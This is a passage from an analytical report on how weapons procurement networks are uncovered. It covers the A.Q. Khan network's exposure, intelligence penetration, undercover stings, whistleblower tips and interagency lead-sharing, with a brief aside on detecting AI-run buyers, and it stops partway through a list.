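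Seized shipments let investigators examine parts earlier. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025 on their way to the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Jerusalem Post reported that one seizure, in June 2025, contained parts for at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. Some of the electronics were less than two years old. The way suppliers had labelled the components helped investigators connect the shipments to Iran-linked networks. However, investigators could get this evidence only after a navy or coastguard stopped a boat carrying the parts.

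## How the A.Q. Khan network was exposed

In early October 2003, American and Italian authorities took five containers of centrifuge parts off the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya. They knew which ship to stop because American and British intelligence had spent years watching the network behind the shipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had set up the network in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan's nuclear programme. He later used it to sell enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

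Official inquiries, court proceedings and company invoices document parts of the case well. Accounts of the intelligence operation rely much more on former officials and members of the network, who contradict one another and often had reasons to defend their own conduct.

### From buying to selling

In 1972 Khan began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence soon started monitoring him because he asked technical questions unrelated to his job. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied centrifuge designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes how Khan's buyers then took the drawings to Urenco's suppliers and offered more than the asking price, which encouraged the suppliers to keep quiet.

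Investigators soon discovered the buying. In 1978 a British company's sale of centrifuge electronics led them to Khan, and the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against it. American intelligence officials also twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, so they could keep watching him.

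In the mid-1980s, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Laufer writes that Western intelligence completely missed this shift from importing to exporting. BIS now lists an order for more parts than a country can use as a red flag, but to notice Khan's excess orders, an outsider would have had to know how many centrifuges Pakistan was building.

Iran was the first known customer. At a meeting in Dubai in 1987, its officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan sent representatives and received less than a quarter of the money, which suggests that his European partners were more than hired suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reported that, according to two former American officials, the CIA learned in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran. Robert Einhorn, who joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in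 1991, recalled that officials thought Khan was traveling so often to arrange imports and that the Iranian connection had lapsed. But in 1994 or 1995, the network shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran.

There were other warnings. In 1995 UN inspectors found an Iraqi memo describing a 1990 offer from Khan to sell Iraq a bomb design. Iraq apparently suspected a trap and declined, and the inspectors could not establish whether the memo was genuine. In late 1998 American intelligence picked up evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. When a senior American diplomat raised the matter in Islamabad in January 1999, Pakistan's prime minister said the cooperation was only conventional. It is still unclear how much of the technology North Korea received.

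### Who supplied Libya

Libya approached Khan in 1997 for a complete enrichment plant. In 2000 it ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, the more advanced of Khan's two models. Each centrifuge has about 100 different components, so the order came to roughly a million parts, as Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. The network hired workshops in several countries to make the parts, and most of them sent their products to Dubai for repackaging.

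The main participants had very different fates. Much of the information below comes from Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*.

| Participant | Role in the Libyan order | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai | Organised production and shipping, and paid suppliers | Malaysia held him for four years without charge |
| Gulf Technical Industries, Dubai | Served as a front company for orders and deliveries | Its founder, Peter Griffin, denied dealing with Libya or in nuclear equipment; nobody prosecuted him |
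| Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), Malaysia | Made aluminium centrifuge parts | Police concluded that its managers did not know what the parts were for |
| Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, Switzerland | Supplied parts and machinery; Urs oversaw production at SCOPE | Pleaded guilty in 2012; none of them had to serve more time in prison |
| Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer in Switzerland | Responsible for the equipment that moves uranium gas through the plant | Sentenced to five and a half years, served two |
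| Gerhard Wisser, Daniel Geiges and Johan Meyer, South Africa | Had that equipment built | Wisser and Geiges served mostly house arrest; Meyer gave evidence in return for his freedom |

Tahir had met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. In 2001 Tahir approached SCOPE, part of a Malaysian oil-services group, with an order that its staff took to be for oil and gas parts. SCOPE's factory had about 30 permanent employees. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) records four shipments to Aryash Trading, a Dubai firm, between December 2002 and August 2003. The police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, which matches the $3.4 million reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005). Laufer's figure of $13 million probably comes from mistaking ringgit for dollars.

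Whenever the staff finished a component, Urs Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

Inspecting the goods would not have revealed much either. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who had difficulty confirming that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The experts said that one had to know about the network first. A customs officer who opened one of the boxes in Dubai would probably have seen ordinary machine parts.

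The police report warrants some caution, because the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was the Malaysian prime minister's son. According to the report, the factory's aluminium was not a controlled product. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice, addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE, for high-strength tubes of a type on dual-use control lists. The managers may still not have known what the tubes were for, but the supplier had a reason to ask.

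### How the agencies got inside

The CIA knew about Khan's purchases for Pakistan in the 1970s but did not watch his foreign sales closely until the late 1990s. James Lawler, a former CIA operations officer, dates the groundwork to 1994, when the agency asked him to develop operations against nuclear supply chains. The CIA set up front companies abroad that posed as vendors of nuclear-related parts and sold deliberately defective equipment. According to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*, Lawler said no more than ten people at headquarters worked exclusively on this.

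These are the recollections of one participant, Lawler, who did not say when the front companies first dealt with Khan's network. At least one of his numbers looks wrong. He said the *BBC China* was carrying "hundreds of thousands" of nuclear components, but the parts that Malaysian police listed add up to 25,442. The police list may be incomplete, but it is unlikely to have left out most of the cargo.

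Official inquiries provide firmer dates. An American presidential commission concluded in its *Case Study* of Libya that by 2000 there was intelligence showing that the network was sending centrifuge technology there. A British government inquiry, which the Los Angeles Times summarises, gives a similar sequence:

- By April 2000, intelligence showed that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya.
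- Five months later, the agencies learned that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts.
- In March 2002, British analysts concluded that Khan had moved his base to Dubai and established production in Malaysia.
- By January 2003, British officials thought it would be dangerous to let him continue.

The agencies therefore knew about production in Malaysia nine months before the first of SCOPE's four recorded shipments. Much of this information probably came from intercepted telephone calls and emails, which became easier to collect once the network moved work out of Pakistan. George Tenet, the CIA's former director, later said of Khan that "we were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms", but gave no details of how.

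Accounts differ on when Urs Tinner began cooperating with the CIA. The New York Times reported that the agency recruited him in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother, according to Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*. Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003, though he may have been a reluctant source earlier. At the family's trial in 2012, his father, Friedrich, said that he alone had made the first contact and had then expected his sons to join him. The family's contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, is dated 18 June 2003 and involved a $1 million payment.

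The contract shows that the Tinners were working for the CIA by June 2003, but they may have started earlier. In company documents from March 2002, Urs Tinner complains about poor-quality aluminium tubes. The Institute for Science and International Security takes this as a sign that he still wanted the centrifuges to work, although he has said that he falsified some of the parts. But an informant would also have had to reject bad metal to keep Tahir's trust, so the complaint is weak evidence of when he began working for the CIA.

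The trial could not settle the matter because the Tinners refused to describe their work for the CIA in detail and the United States gave the court no legal assistance. Under American pressure, the Swiss government had also secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files, and prosecutors had to rebuild their case from surviving copies. The judges thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and because they feared the consequences of refusing. Tahir, who had paid the Tinners 22.5 million Swiss francs, was by then slow to pay.

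There may have been another informant. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* cites a Libyan source who said that the Libyan government suspected Tahir, because CIA officers had played a recording of a 1997 meeting that only he, Khan and two Libyans attended. If the recording was genuine, the CIA had penetrated the network earlier than the official inquiries indicate. But this account comes from one anonymous source, who also said that the Americans had promised Tahir safety, which does not fit well with the four years he spent in a Malaysian prison.

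### From the *BBC China* to Khan's confession

In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip about a shipment leaving the Malaysian factory for Libya. The parts went first to Dubai, where Tahir had them loaded onto the *BBC China* in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. American satellites followed the ship through the Suez Canal. The German government and the shipping company then helped divert it, and a US Navy vessel escorted it to the Italian port of Taranto, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*.

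The agencies kept the seizure secret for weeks while they collected more information. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers told Malaysian police about Tahir and SCOPE. The logo pointed the police to a factory, and the factory's delivery notes led to the firms in Dubai. But the police found no document showing that SCOPE had sent anything to Libya.

In March 2003, before the seizure, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi approached MI6 with an offer to discuss the country's weapons programmes. The talks were still unresolved that summer. Gaddafi announced on 19 December that Libya would give up the programmes, and American officials say that the seizure finally persuaded him. Corera calls the decision a lucky break and says that Libya had its own reasons for it. The timing suggests that the seizure put pressure on Libya in an existing negotiation.

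Libya then gave investigators evidence that years of monitoring had not produced, including the network's customer records and products. Inspectors arrived in January 2004 and helped remove about 500 tons of nuclear equipment. Libyan officials also handed over two plastic shopping bags containing plans for a Chinese-designed nuclear warhead.

This evidence made it harder for Pakistan to protect Khan. Tenet had confronted President Pervez Musharraf in New York before Libya's announcement. In early 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told Musharraf that the United States would soon make its information public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February, and Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly.

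### What the penetration missed

The largest omission was a factory near Johannesburg. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser to find a company that could make "certain pipe work systems". Wisser recruited Johan Meyer, an acquaintance from South Africa's former nuclear programme, and later received a $1 million commission. Meyer's company, Tradefin, spent three years building a two-storey steel system to feed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the enriched product.

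Meyer later admitted he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, but said nobody had told him where it was going. His lawyer said it stood in the open at the factory, where visitors could see it. The system was complete by May 2003. Workers then took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers, but the shipping instructions never came.

The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the first lead was a lathe that Gulf Technical Industries had sent to Tradefin in late 2000 to make rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges. Tradefin could not get the right steel and returned the lathe a year later. American investigators found it in Libya, with import and export records that led them back to South Africa.

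In December 2003 the United States asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin. At first the police found only evidence that the lathe had come and gone. They raided the factory on 1 September 2004 and found the 11 containers, along with trunks of designs and a videotape of Khan's laboratory. Wisser had urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings. The police might have arrived too late if Meyer had not been reluctant to destroy something that belonged to the client and that he regarded as a work of art.

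Tahir told investigators about part of the South African operation, although the Los Angeles Times reports that he did not disclose it. The Malaysian police report, published more than six months before the raid, includes his statement that Lerch had tried and failed to obtain pipes for Libya from South Africa. His account of the result was false or mistaken, but he had named the country and one of the middlemen. Together with the lathe records, this was a good reason to search for more than a lathe. It is unclear whether anyone connected the statement to the records before the raid.

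Another container reached Libya after the seizure. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), an International Atomic Energy Agency report quoted in Business Recorder and Mail & Guardian, states that a shipment of advanced centrifuge parts arrived in March 2004, having "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the *BBC China*. Libya itself notified the agency, so there is little reason to doubt the report.

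A nuclear expert told Reuters that the parts in this container came from Turkey through Dubai. This fits Tahir's account, since he had also told the Malaysian police that the searchers left a Turkish supplier's consignment on the ship. The police published his statement before the container arrived. Tahir also claimed to have sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure. The searchers in Taranto had the right ship and knew its destination, but they missed at least one container.

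Some of the network's other business remains unexplained. In June 2004 an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that Libya had never received some of the centrifuge parts it ordered. The suppliers may have cheated Libya or taken the parts back, or another customer may have received them. Corera reports that intelligence agencies overheard the network's businessmen discussing another customer. By 2006 the agencies had not identified that customer with certainty.

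### Did the agencies wait too long?

Einhorn, who left the State Department in August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times, "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time." Officials debated whether to act immediately or to learn more and remove the whole network later, and those who wanted to wait prevailed. The CIA and the National Security Agency also feared exposing their sources. Critics inside the government thought the agencies had become too attached to collecting information.

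Other officials said the intelligence from 2000 and 2001 was too limited to act on. A State Department decision in spring 2003 gives this view some support. The department penalised Khan's laboratory for missile deals but said it had insufficient evidence to do so for nuclear ones. British officials had decided months earlier that letting Khan continue was dangerous. Both judgements could be right, since intelligence may convince the people who collect it but be too secret or fragmentary to justify a public penalty.

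The agencies also had trouble finding a way to stop Khan. Corera writes that American and British officials debated blowing up some of the Malaysian plants and rejected the idea. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and after September 2001 the United States again needed Pakistan as an ally. Einhorn's claim is therefore more convincing for individual shipments and foreign factories than for Khan himself.

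George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert, objected that he could not see what waiting had gained, because Iran had obtained centrifuge equipment and knowledge in the meantime. This is a serious criticism of how governments handled Khan in the 1980s and 1990s, but a less convincing one of the decision to keep watching after 2000, because Iran's last known contact with the network was around 1999.

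Libya is a better test of that decision because it received the warhead plans in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified it as a suspected customer. John Wolf, then a senior State Department official, defended the operation as a textbook success but was unsure whether the agencies had known about the plans before Libya disclosed them.

The delay did less damage in Libya than analysts feared. In 2001 American intelligence estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, eight years sooner than its previous estimate. The presidential commission found this date unrealistic, because analysts had often treated buying equipment as proof that Libya could make it work. Libya gave up the equipment, but designs are harder to recover because they are easy to copy, and from 2002 members of the network were putting theirs on CDs.

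The case for waiting weakened in the summer of 2002, when the network realised it was under surveillance and began shredding papers and deleting emails. It had more than a year to do this before the *BBC China* seizure. Earlier arrests might have saved those records and kept SCOPE's parts from being made. But they might have left the South African plant undiscovered, since the lathe that led to it turned up only after Libya let inspectors in.

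## Informants, undercover suppliers and mistakes

The Tinners helped the CIA partly for money, and investigators found Glocom because of a label on some boxes. Cases like these support a common claim that procurement networks are discovered mainly because people make mistakes, want money or change sides. The claim matters for detecting an AI-run buyer, since AI agents may not make mistakes or defect as people do.

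Testing it requires knowing the first lead in each case, the information that started the investigation. The first lead is often different from the evidence that later convicts someone. For example, the emails in a court file may come from a search that an informant's tip made possible.

The table covers twelve investigations outside the Khan network. "First" marks the first lead and "later" marks what followed. "Used" means a method played a part, but it is unclear whether it came first.

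| Case | Tip or defection | Sting | Careless message or document | Leak | Routine check | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asher Karni, switches for Pakistan (2003) | First: anonymous source | | Later: seized emails | | | |
| Amir Ardebili, military parts for Iran (2004) | First: American companies | Later: fake arms dealers | Later: seized laptop | | | |
| Fuyi Sun, carbon fibre for China (2011) | | First: fake supplier | | | | |
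| Jiang Yan, microchips for China (2012) | First: industry sources | Later: undercover buyers | | | | |
| Glocom, North Korean radios (2016) | | | | | First: intercepted air shipment, reason unknown | Later: company and website records |
| TE Connectivity, first investigation (2017) | First: internal report | | | | | |
| TE Connectivity, second investigation (2019) | Later: sales employee | | First: distributor's email | | | |
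| Sahara Thunder, Iranian drones for Russia (2024) | | | | First: hacked emails | | |
| Nicholas Kaiga, aluminium tubes for Iran (charged 2012) | | Used | | | | |
| Jacques Monsieur, jet engines for Iran (2009) | | Used | | | | |
| Nasriddinov and Goltsev, electronics for Russia (2022) | | | Used: messages | | Used: detained shipment | |
| Alexander Suvorov, microelectronics for Russia (extradited 2026) | | | | | | |

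The Sun, Yan and Kaiga cases come from the Belfer Center's *The Long Arm*, a study of American investigations abroad based on court records and interviews with officials.

Eight of the twelve cases have a known first lead, and none of those eight began with data analysis. Four began with a tip, and one each with a sting, a careless email, a leak and an intercepted shipment.

This supports only part of the claim, because none of the eight is known to have begun with a defector from the buying network. Companies that had noticed suspicious enquiries brought Ardebili and Yan to the authorities' attention. Yan had asked at a trade show how manufacturers detect counterfeit chips. These two tips could equally count as successful red-flag checks, which would leave two tips and three routine checks. In this sample, outsiders whom the networks had to deal with exposed them more often than their own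 members did.

In February 2024, hackers opposed to the Iranian government released emails from Sahara Thunder, a company widely regarded as a front for Iran's military. Meduza's *It can fly for as long as you want* (2024) found new details of Russia's drone purchases in the 10 gigabytes of documents, and evidence that Iran was buying surveillance airships from Russia. Defense One (2024) could not confirm that the files were authentic, partly because much of their metadata was missing. The leak was a first lead for outsiders, but intelligence agencies may already have known about the company.

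### What one tip made possible

Asher Karni ran an electronics company in Cape Town. In June 2003 a dealer in Islamabad asked him for triggered spark gaps, which are fast electrical switches used in machines that break up kidney stones but also able to detonate nuclear weapons. The manufacturer's French sales representative told Karni that he would need an American export licence and would have to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa. Karni first declined the order, then tried to get 200 switches through a broker in New Jersey.

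In July an anonymous source told American agents about the purchase and its real destination. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005), the manufacturer agreed to disable the switches before they shipped. Agents then tracked the first 66 through South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. In December, American agents searched the broker's office while South African police searched Karni's and seized his emails. Agents arrested Karni at Denver airport on 1 January 2004.

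The sales representative had asked the right questions, but Karni went to another seller. The tip succeeded because the source knew about both the broker and the destination. The source's identity and motive are not public, so we can't tell whether the source exposed Karni out of greed or after changing sides.

Karni faced 87 to 108 months in prison under the sentencing guidelines, but the judge gave him 36 because he had helped the government after his arrest. A grand jury indicted the Islamabad dealer in April 2005. Prosecutors can offer a shorter sentence in return for information only after they have found someone to arrest.

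### How an undercover supplier works

In a supplier sting, agents set up a company that appears to sell what procurement networks need. A real supplier that becomes suspicious should refuse the order, and then it learns nothing more about the buyer. An undercover supplier can keep negotiating and record what the buyer wants, how he plans to pay and which route the goods will take.

The best-documented example is the operation against Amir Ardebili, a broker in the Iranian city of Shiraz. In 2004 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) rented an office in Yardley, Pennsylvania, for an undercover company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Shadow War* (2010) describes how agents created backdated tax records, left fake invoices on a desk and installed hidden cameras. They also asked real companies for help. When a local factory owner reported an enquiry about fighter-jet parts, an agent told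 him to refer the buyer to the undercover company.

Ardebili, who called himself "Alex Dave" and used a forwarding address in Dubai, soon asked the Yardley office for prices. To win his trust, the agents had a British arms dealer recommend a second fake company, in a Baltic country. An agent known as Darius ran it and posed as a Russian. Darius haggled over deposits because a seller who accepted any terms would have looked suspicious.

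In October 2007 Ardebili travelled to Tbilisi, Georgia, to meet his suppliers, and Georgian police arrested him. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Inventive U.S. Sting Operation Catches Iran-Based Military Equipment Smuggler* reports that ICE seized his laptop and that the authorities kept the case secret while they followed leads from it. The laptop may have been more valuable than the arrest, because Ardebili had sent thousands of requests to American companies on behalf of the Iranian government. A US judge sentenced him to five years in prison in December 2009.

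### Why brokers take the bait

Ardebili had left a job at a state electronics company to make more money. He had to compete with other brokers for Iran's orders, and most of the American companies he wrote to ignored him. A broker in this position earns nothing until somebody agrees to sell, so turning away a willing supplier is costly.

Fuyi Sun took an even clearer risk. In 2011 he tried to buy carbon fibre from a fake aerospace company that the FBI had set up, according to the Belfer Center. He broke off the talks because he suspected that the FBI was watching him, but contacted the same company again in 2015. Agents arrested him in 2016, after he travelled to the United States, paid them $25,000 in cash and explained how he would relabel the goods.

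Conflict Armament Research found that many intermediaries are in the trade for profit, but not all of them are easy targets for a sting. A wholesaler who can get the same chips from a regular distributor has no need to try an unfamiliar company. Stings work better against brokers who need tightly controlled goods and can't find a seller.

Undercover operations are also slow and expensive. The Ardebili investigation took three years to reach an arrest. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Los Angeles Times report that the CIA spent $100 million on 11 undercover storefronts abroad, all but one of which failed. Even a successful sting may catch only the person who answers the emails. Agents caught Kaiga, a Belgian middleman, but could not reach his Iranian partner or the partner's companies in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

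### Legal limits on stings

An agency needs legal authority to work undercover, which BIS gained only through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Defendants in American courts can plead entrapment, arguing that agents induced them to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. Agents therefore try to show that the buyer knew the law and was willing to break it. In May 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian arms trafficker sentenced to 5 years*, an agent warned Ardebili in writing that their deal was illegal in the United States, and he replied that he had been in the business for a long time.

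Jurisdiction is usually the larger obstacle. If a suspect lives in a country that won't extradite him, agents may lure him to another country. They normally need that country's government to cooperate in the arrest. ICE's *Operation Shakespeare highlighted in new book* confirms that agents worked with Georgia's government to arrange the Tbilisi meeting. The US Justice Department has maintained since 1989 that American law allows agents to make arrests abroad without the host government's consent, even if this violates customary international law. Such arrests are rare and require the attorney general's approval.

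An arrest may still not lead to a trial. Extradition often requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and many countries have no equivalent of American sanctions law. Belfer Center describes three Iranian cases that failed at this stage:

- Thailand refused in 2008 to extradite Jamshid Ghassemi, who had tried to buy missile-guidance sensors. His lawyers had argued, among other things, that the treaty excluded military offences.
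- Hong Kong released Yousef Boushvash, whom a sting had caught seeking fighter-jet parts, after instructions from the Chinese government. He then disappeared.
- Britain approved the extradition of Nosratollah Tajik, a former ambassador who had tried to buy night-vision equipment in a sting. He won his appeal in 2012 because the process had taken too long.

Arnold and Salisbury's *Going it Alone* finds that American enforcement abroad can disrupt networks that other countries do not act against, but argues that it also gives those countries less reason to enforce export controls themselves. The United States may then need to carry out more stings.

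### Paying for tips

Several American programmes pay for information. The State Department offered $5 million for information leading to the arrest of Karl Lee, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile programme. Lee was already a known suspect. Whistleblower programmes are more likely to reveal a new network, because they pay people to report violations the government may not know about.

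FinCEN has accepted tips on money laundering and sanctions violations since 2021. It received 12 new tips that year, 74 in 2022, 143 in 2023 and 116 in 2024, and projected 120 for 2025. FinCEN does not say how many of these tips concerned weapons procurement. Only eight people had applied for an award by the end of 2024.

The programme's rules were still incomplete in April 2026, when FinCEN proposed awards of 10–30% of the penalties collected. It expects about 250 new tips a year within three years of the final rule taking effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose programme dates from 2010, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, according to American Banker's *Fincen's failure to write whistleblower rules damages its mission*. The SEC polices a much larger set of offences, so even an established sanctions programme might receive far fewer.

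FinCEN's programme also does not cover the Commerce Department's export controls, according to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). FinCEN could pass a tip about a breach of those controls to BIS, but the informant might not qualify for an award. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a separate reward programme at BIS, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill was pending in the House of Representatives that June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) reports.

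IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* argues that the bill's award programme would probably pay for itself, since the SEC programme it copies helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. However, awards based on collected penalties are worth most to people who report wealthy suppliers or banks. A clerk at a front company in Hong Kong might get nothing, because the United States may never collect a penalty from the company. The Justice Department's pilot programme, which began in 2024, bases its awards on forfeited assets, so it could reward a tip that leads officials to a front company's bank account.

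### What the table cannot show

The table contains only networks that somebody found. A network whose members made no mistakes and never contacted an undercover agent would be missing, so the cases can't show how often networks survive without errors. Most of the cases are American, and many became public through prosecutions, which favours stings because agents design them to produce evidence for a trial.

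Court papers often leave out how a case began. In an affidavit about smuggling to Russia, a special agent of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2024) wrote that the document was meant only to establish probable cause and did not contain everything he knew. Intelligence agencies may withhold information even from prosecutors. In the case against Gotthard Lerch, a member of the Khan network, German prosecutors dropped serious charges because the CIA and British intelligence would not share what they had. Some of the tips and seizures in the table could therefore have come from secret sources.

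The two Russian electronics prosecutions show the problem. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Goltsev complained in messages to Nasriddinov in November 2022 that shipping to Russia had become "dangerous", and discussed a shipment that US officials had detained at New York's Kennedy Airport. The messages are strong evidence that the two men knew what they were doing. But officials had already detained the shipment by then, so something other than the messages probably drew the officials' attention first.

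In October 2026 Sweden extradited Alexander Suvorov to the United States, where prosecutors allege that he used Hong Kong front companies to buy American components for Russia in 2022 and 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026) describes orders and wire transfers to several American suppliers. The case could have started with a bank's report on those transfers, a supplier's suspicions or an informant.

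### The case for data analysis

The opposing view is that analysts searching payment and trade records now start more cases than tips or stings do. *The Long Arm*, from about 2019, provides some support, describing financial measures as the most common way to disrupt procurement networks and saying that some help identify members. In 2016, for example, prosecutors seized $74 million from 25 bank accounts belonging to Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese company accused of using more than 22 front companies to help a sanctioned North Korean bank.

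That case shows that financial records can reveal much of a network, but it doesn't show that they provided the first lead. Some financial searches begin with a suspect. For instance, FinCEN can ask American banks for transactions involving a particular person, but an investigator must first supply the name.

BIS found 13% of reviewed bank reports useful, which is stronger support, though that figure doesn't separate new cases from existing ones. Data analysis may also lead to a designation or a warning letter to suppliers. Neither requires a trial, so these successes would be less visible in court records.

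The absence of data analysis from the "first" entries is therefore weak evidence against the opposing view, especially since half of the known first leads date from 2012 or earlier. Agencies could provide a better test by publishing the type of first lead for every case they open, including those that never reach court. They could group all secret sources into one category to avoid identifying them.

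## Combining leads across agencies

A first lead is often too weak to justify an investigation, and the facts that would strengthen it may be in another agency's files. Several governments have therefore set up centres where customs officers, export-control officials, prosecutors and intelligence analysts can compare their information.

### Three fragments of one purchase

Suppose three American agencies each receive one piece of information in the same month:

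- BIS hears from a manufacturer that it refused to sell 300 pressure gauges to a trading company in Dubai, which would not name the end user.
- FinCEN receives a bank's report that a new company in Hong Kong paid $96,000 to an instrument dealer in Ohio for goods invoiced to somebody else.
- The customs service has an export declaration from the Ohio dealer for 300 gauges worth $96,000, with a freight forwarder in Turkey as the recipient.

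Each of these has an ordinary explanation. Customers are often vague, related companies pay each other's bills, and forwarders receive goods for their clients. BIS may also see no reason to pursue an order that the manufacturer refused. But an analyst with all three records would notice that the Ohio dealer and the $96,000 appear twice. The analyst would also see that the recipient's telephone number on the declaration is the one the Dubai company gave the manufacturer, so the buyer seems to have found another seller.

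Weak signs become much stronger in combination. Suppose that one in 1,000 foreign buyers of these gauges is a front company, and that each sign (the missing end user, the third-party payment and the forwarder's address) is ten times as common among fronts as among honest buyers. After *n* signs, the odds that the buyer is a front are:

*odds = (1/999) × 10ⁿ*

One sign gives a probability of about 1%, two give 9% and three give 50%. Few investigators would open a case at 1%, but at 50% the Ohio dealer is worth a visit.

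The formula assumes that the signs are independent. If the dealer used the forwarder's address only because the Hong Kong company asked for it when paying, the last two signs are partly the same evidence, and the true probability is lower than the formula gives. Pooling files can make this mistake more likely, because two agencies may have recorded the same rumour, and the second record can look like confirmation of the first.

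### How the American centre works

The main American forum for combining leads is the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Obama created in 2010 through Executive Order 13558. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, runs it, according to ICE's *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*. BIS holds a deputy director's post, and the order also provides for a liaison officer from the intelligence agencies. A federal data listing for the *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*, updated in September 2025, still describes it as the government's primary forum for this work.

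One of the centre's main tasks is deconfliction, which means checking whether agencies are unknowingly pursuing the same target. Kevin Kurland, then a senior enforcement official at BIS, told the Senate that the centre does this for more than 20 federal agencies (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024).

In a typical check, an agency submits a suspect's name, address and telephone number, and the centre looks for them in other agencies' cases. If there is a match, the investigators talk to each other. Without this step, BIS agents might question the Ohio dealer while ICE was using the dealer in a sting against the Dubai company.

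Deconfliction requires little sharing, because the centre only has to reveal that a match exists. But the centre compares cases that agencies have already opened, so it might have nothing to match if BIS never opened a case on the refused order.

### Turning secret intelligence into action

Suppose an intercepted call reveals that the Dubai company buys for a uranium enrichment programme. The intelligence agency will not want to give a customs officer the transcript, because the buyer would stop using that telephone if the transcript came out in court. It can instead pass on the company's name and the type of goods without saying how it knows. The customs service enters the name in its targeting system, and an officer who knows what to look for, but not necessarily why, opens the next shipment.

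A supplier usually learns even less, perhaps only the name in a warning letter. BIS can also use intelligence when deciding whether to refuse an export licence, so the supplier may never learn the full reason for a refusal.

Another option is an end-use check, in which an American official visits the foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and still has the goods. BIS staff have told auditors that other offices, acting on intelligence, give them the names of companies to visit. If the official finds an empty office, the government has evidence it can use openly without revealing the original source.

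### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Strike Force goes further than deconfliction because its members build cases together. The Justice Department and BIS lead it, and it includes agents from the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, as well as prosecutors around the country. An interagency group of analysts supports them from Washington.

New York Law Journal's *In the 'Strike Zone'* reports that the Strike Force began in February 2023 and announced 14 criminal cases in its first year and at least 20 by September 2025. Russia was the destination in more than half of them. Some were elaborate schemes with companies in several countries, but others involved people carrying goods to Iran in their luggage. A single agency might have solved the simpler cases, so the total doesn't show how much the agencies gained by working together.

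One practical advantage of combining leads is that prosecutors can bring criminal charges while BIS suspends export privileges, and neither can do both. In the case against Nasriddinov and Goltsev, from the previous section, agents arrested the two men and a third suspect on 31 October 2023. A week later, BIS suspended the export privileges of seven people and three companies that it believed were part of the network.

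The Strike Force was still operating in September 2025, but neither of the BIS officials whose 2026 testimony appears below mentioned it. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a related group, Task Force KleptoCapture, which had worked on the same case (Fortune 2025). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the department also disbanded the corporate enforcement unit in its National Security Division.

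### One lead that moved between agencies

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an unusually detailed account of an open investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of violating export controls on chips.

1. In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion, and opened an investigation.
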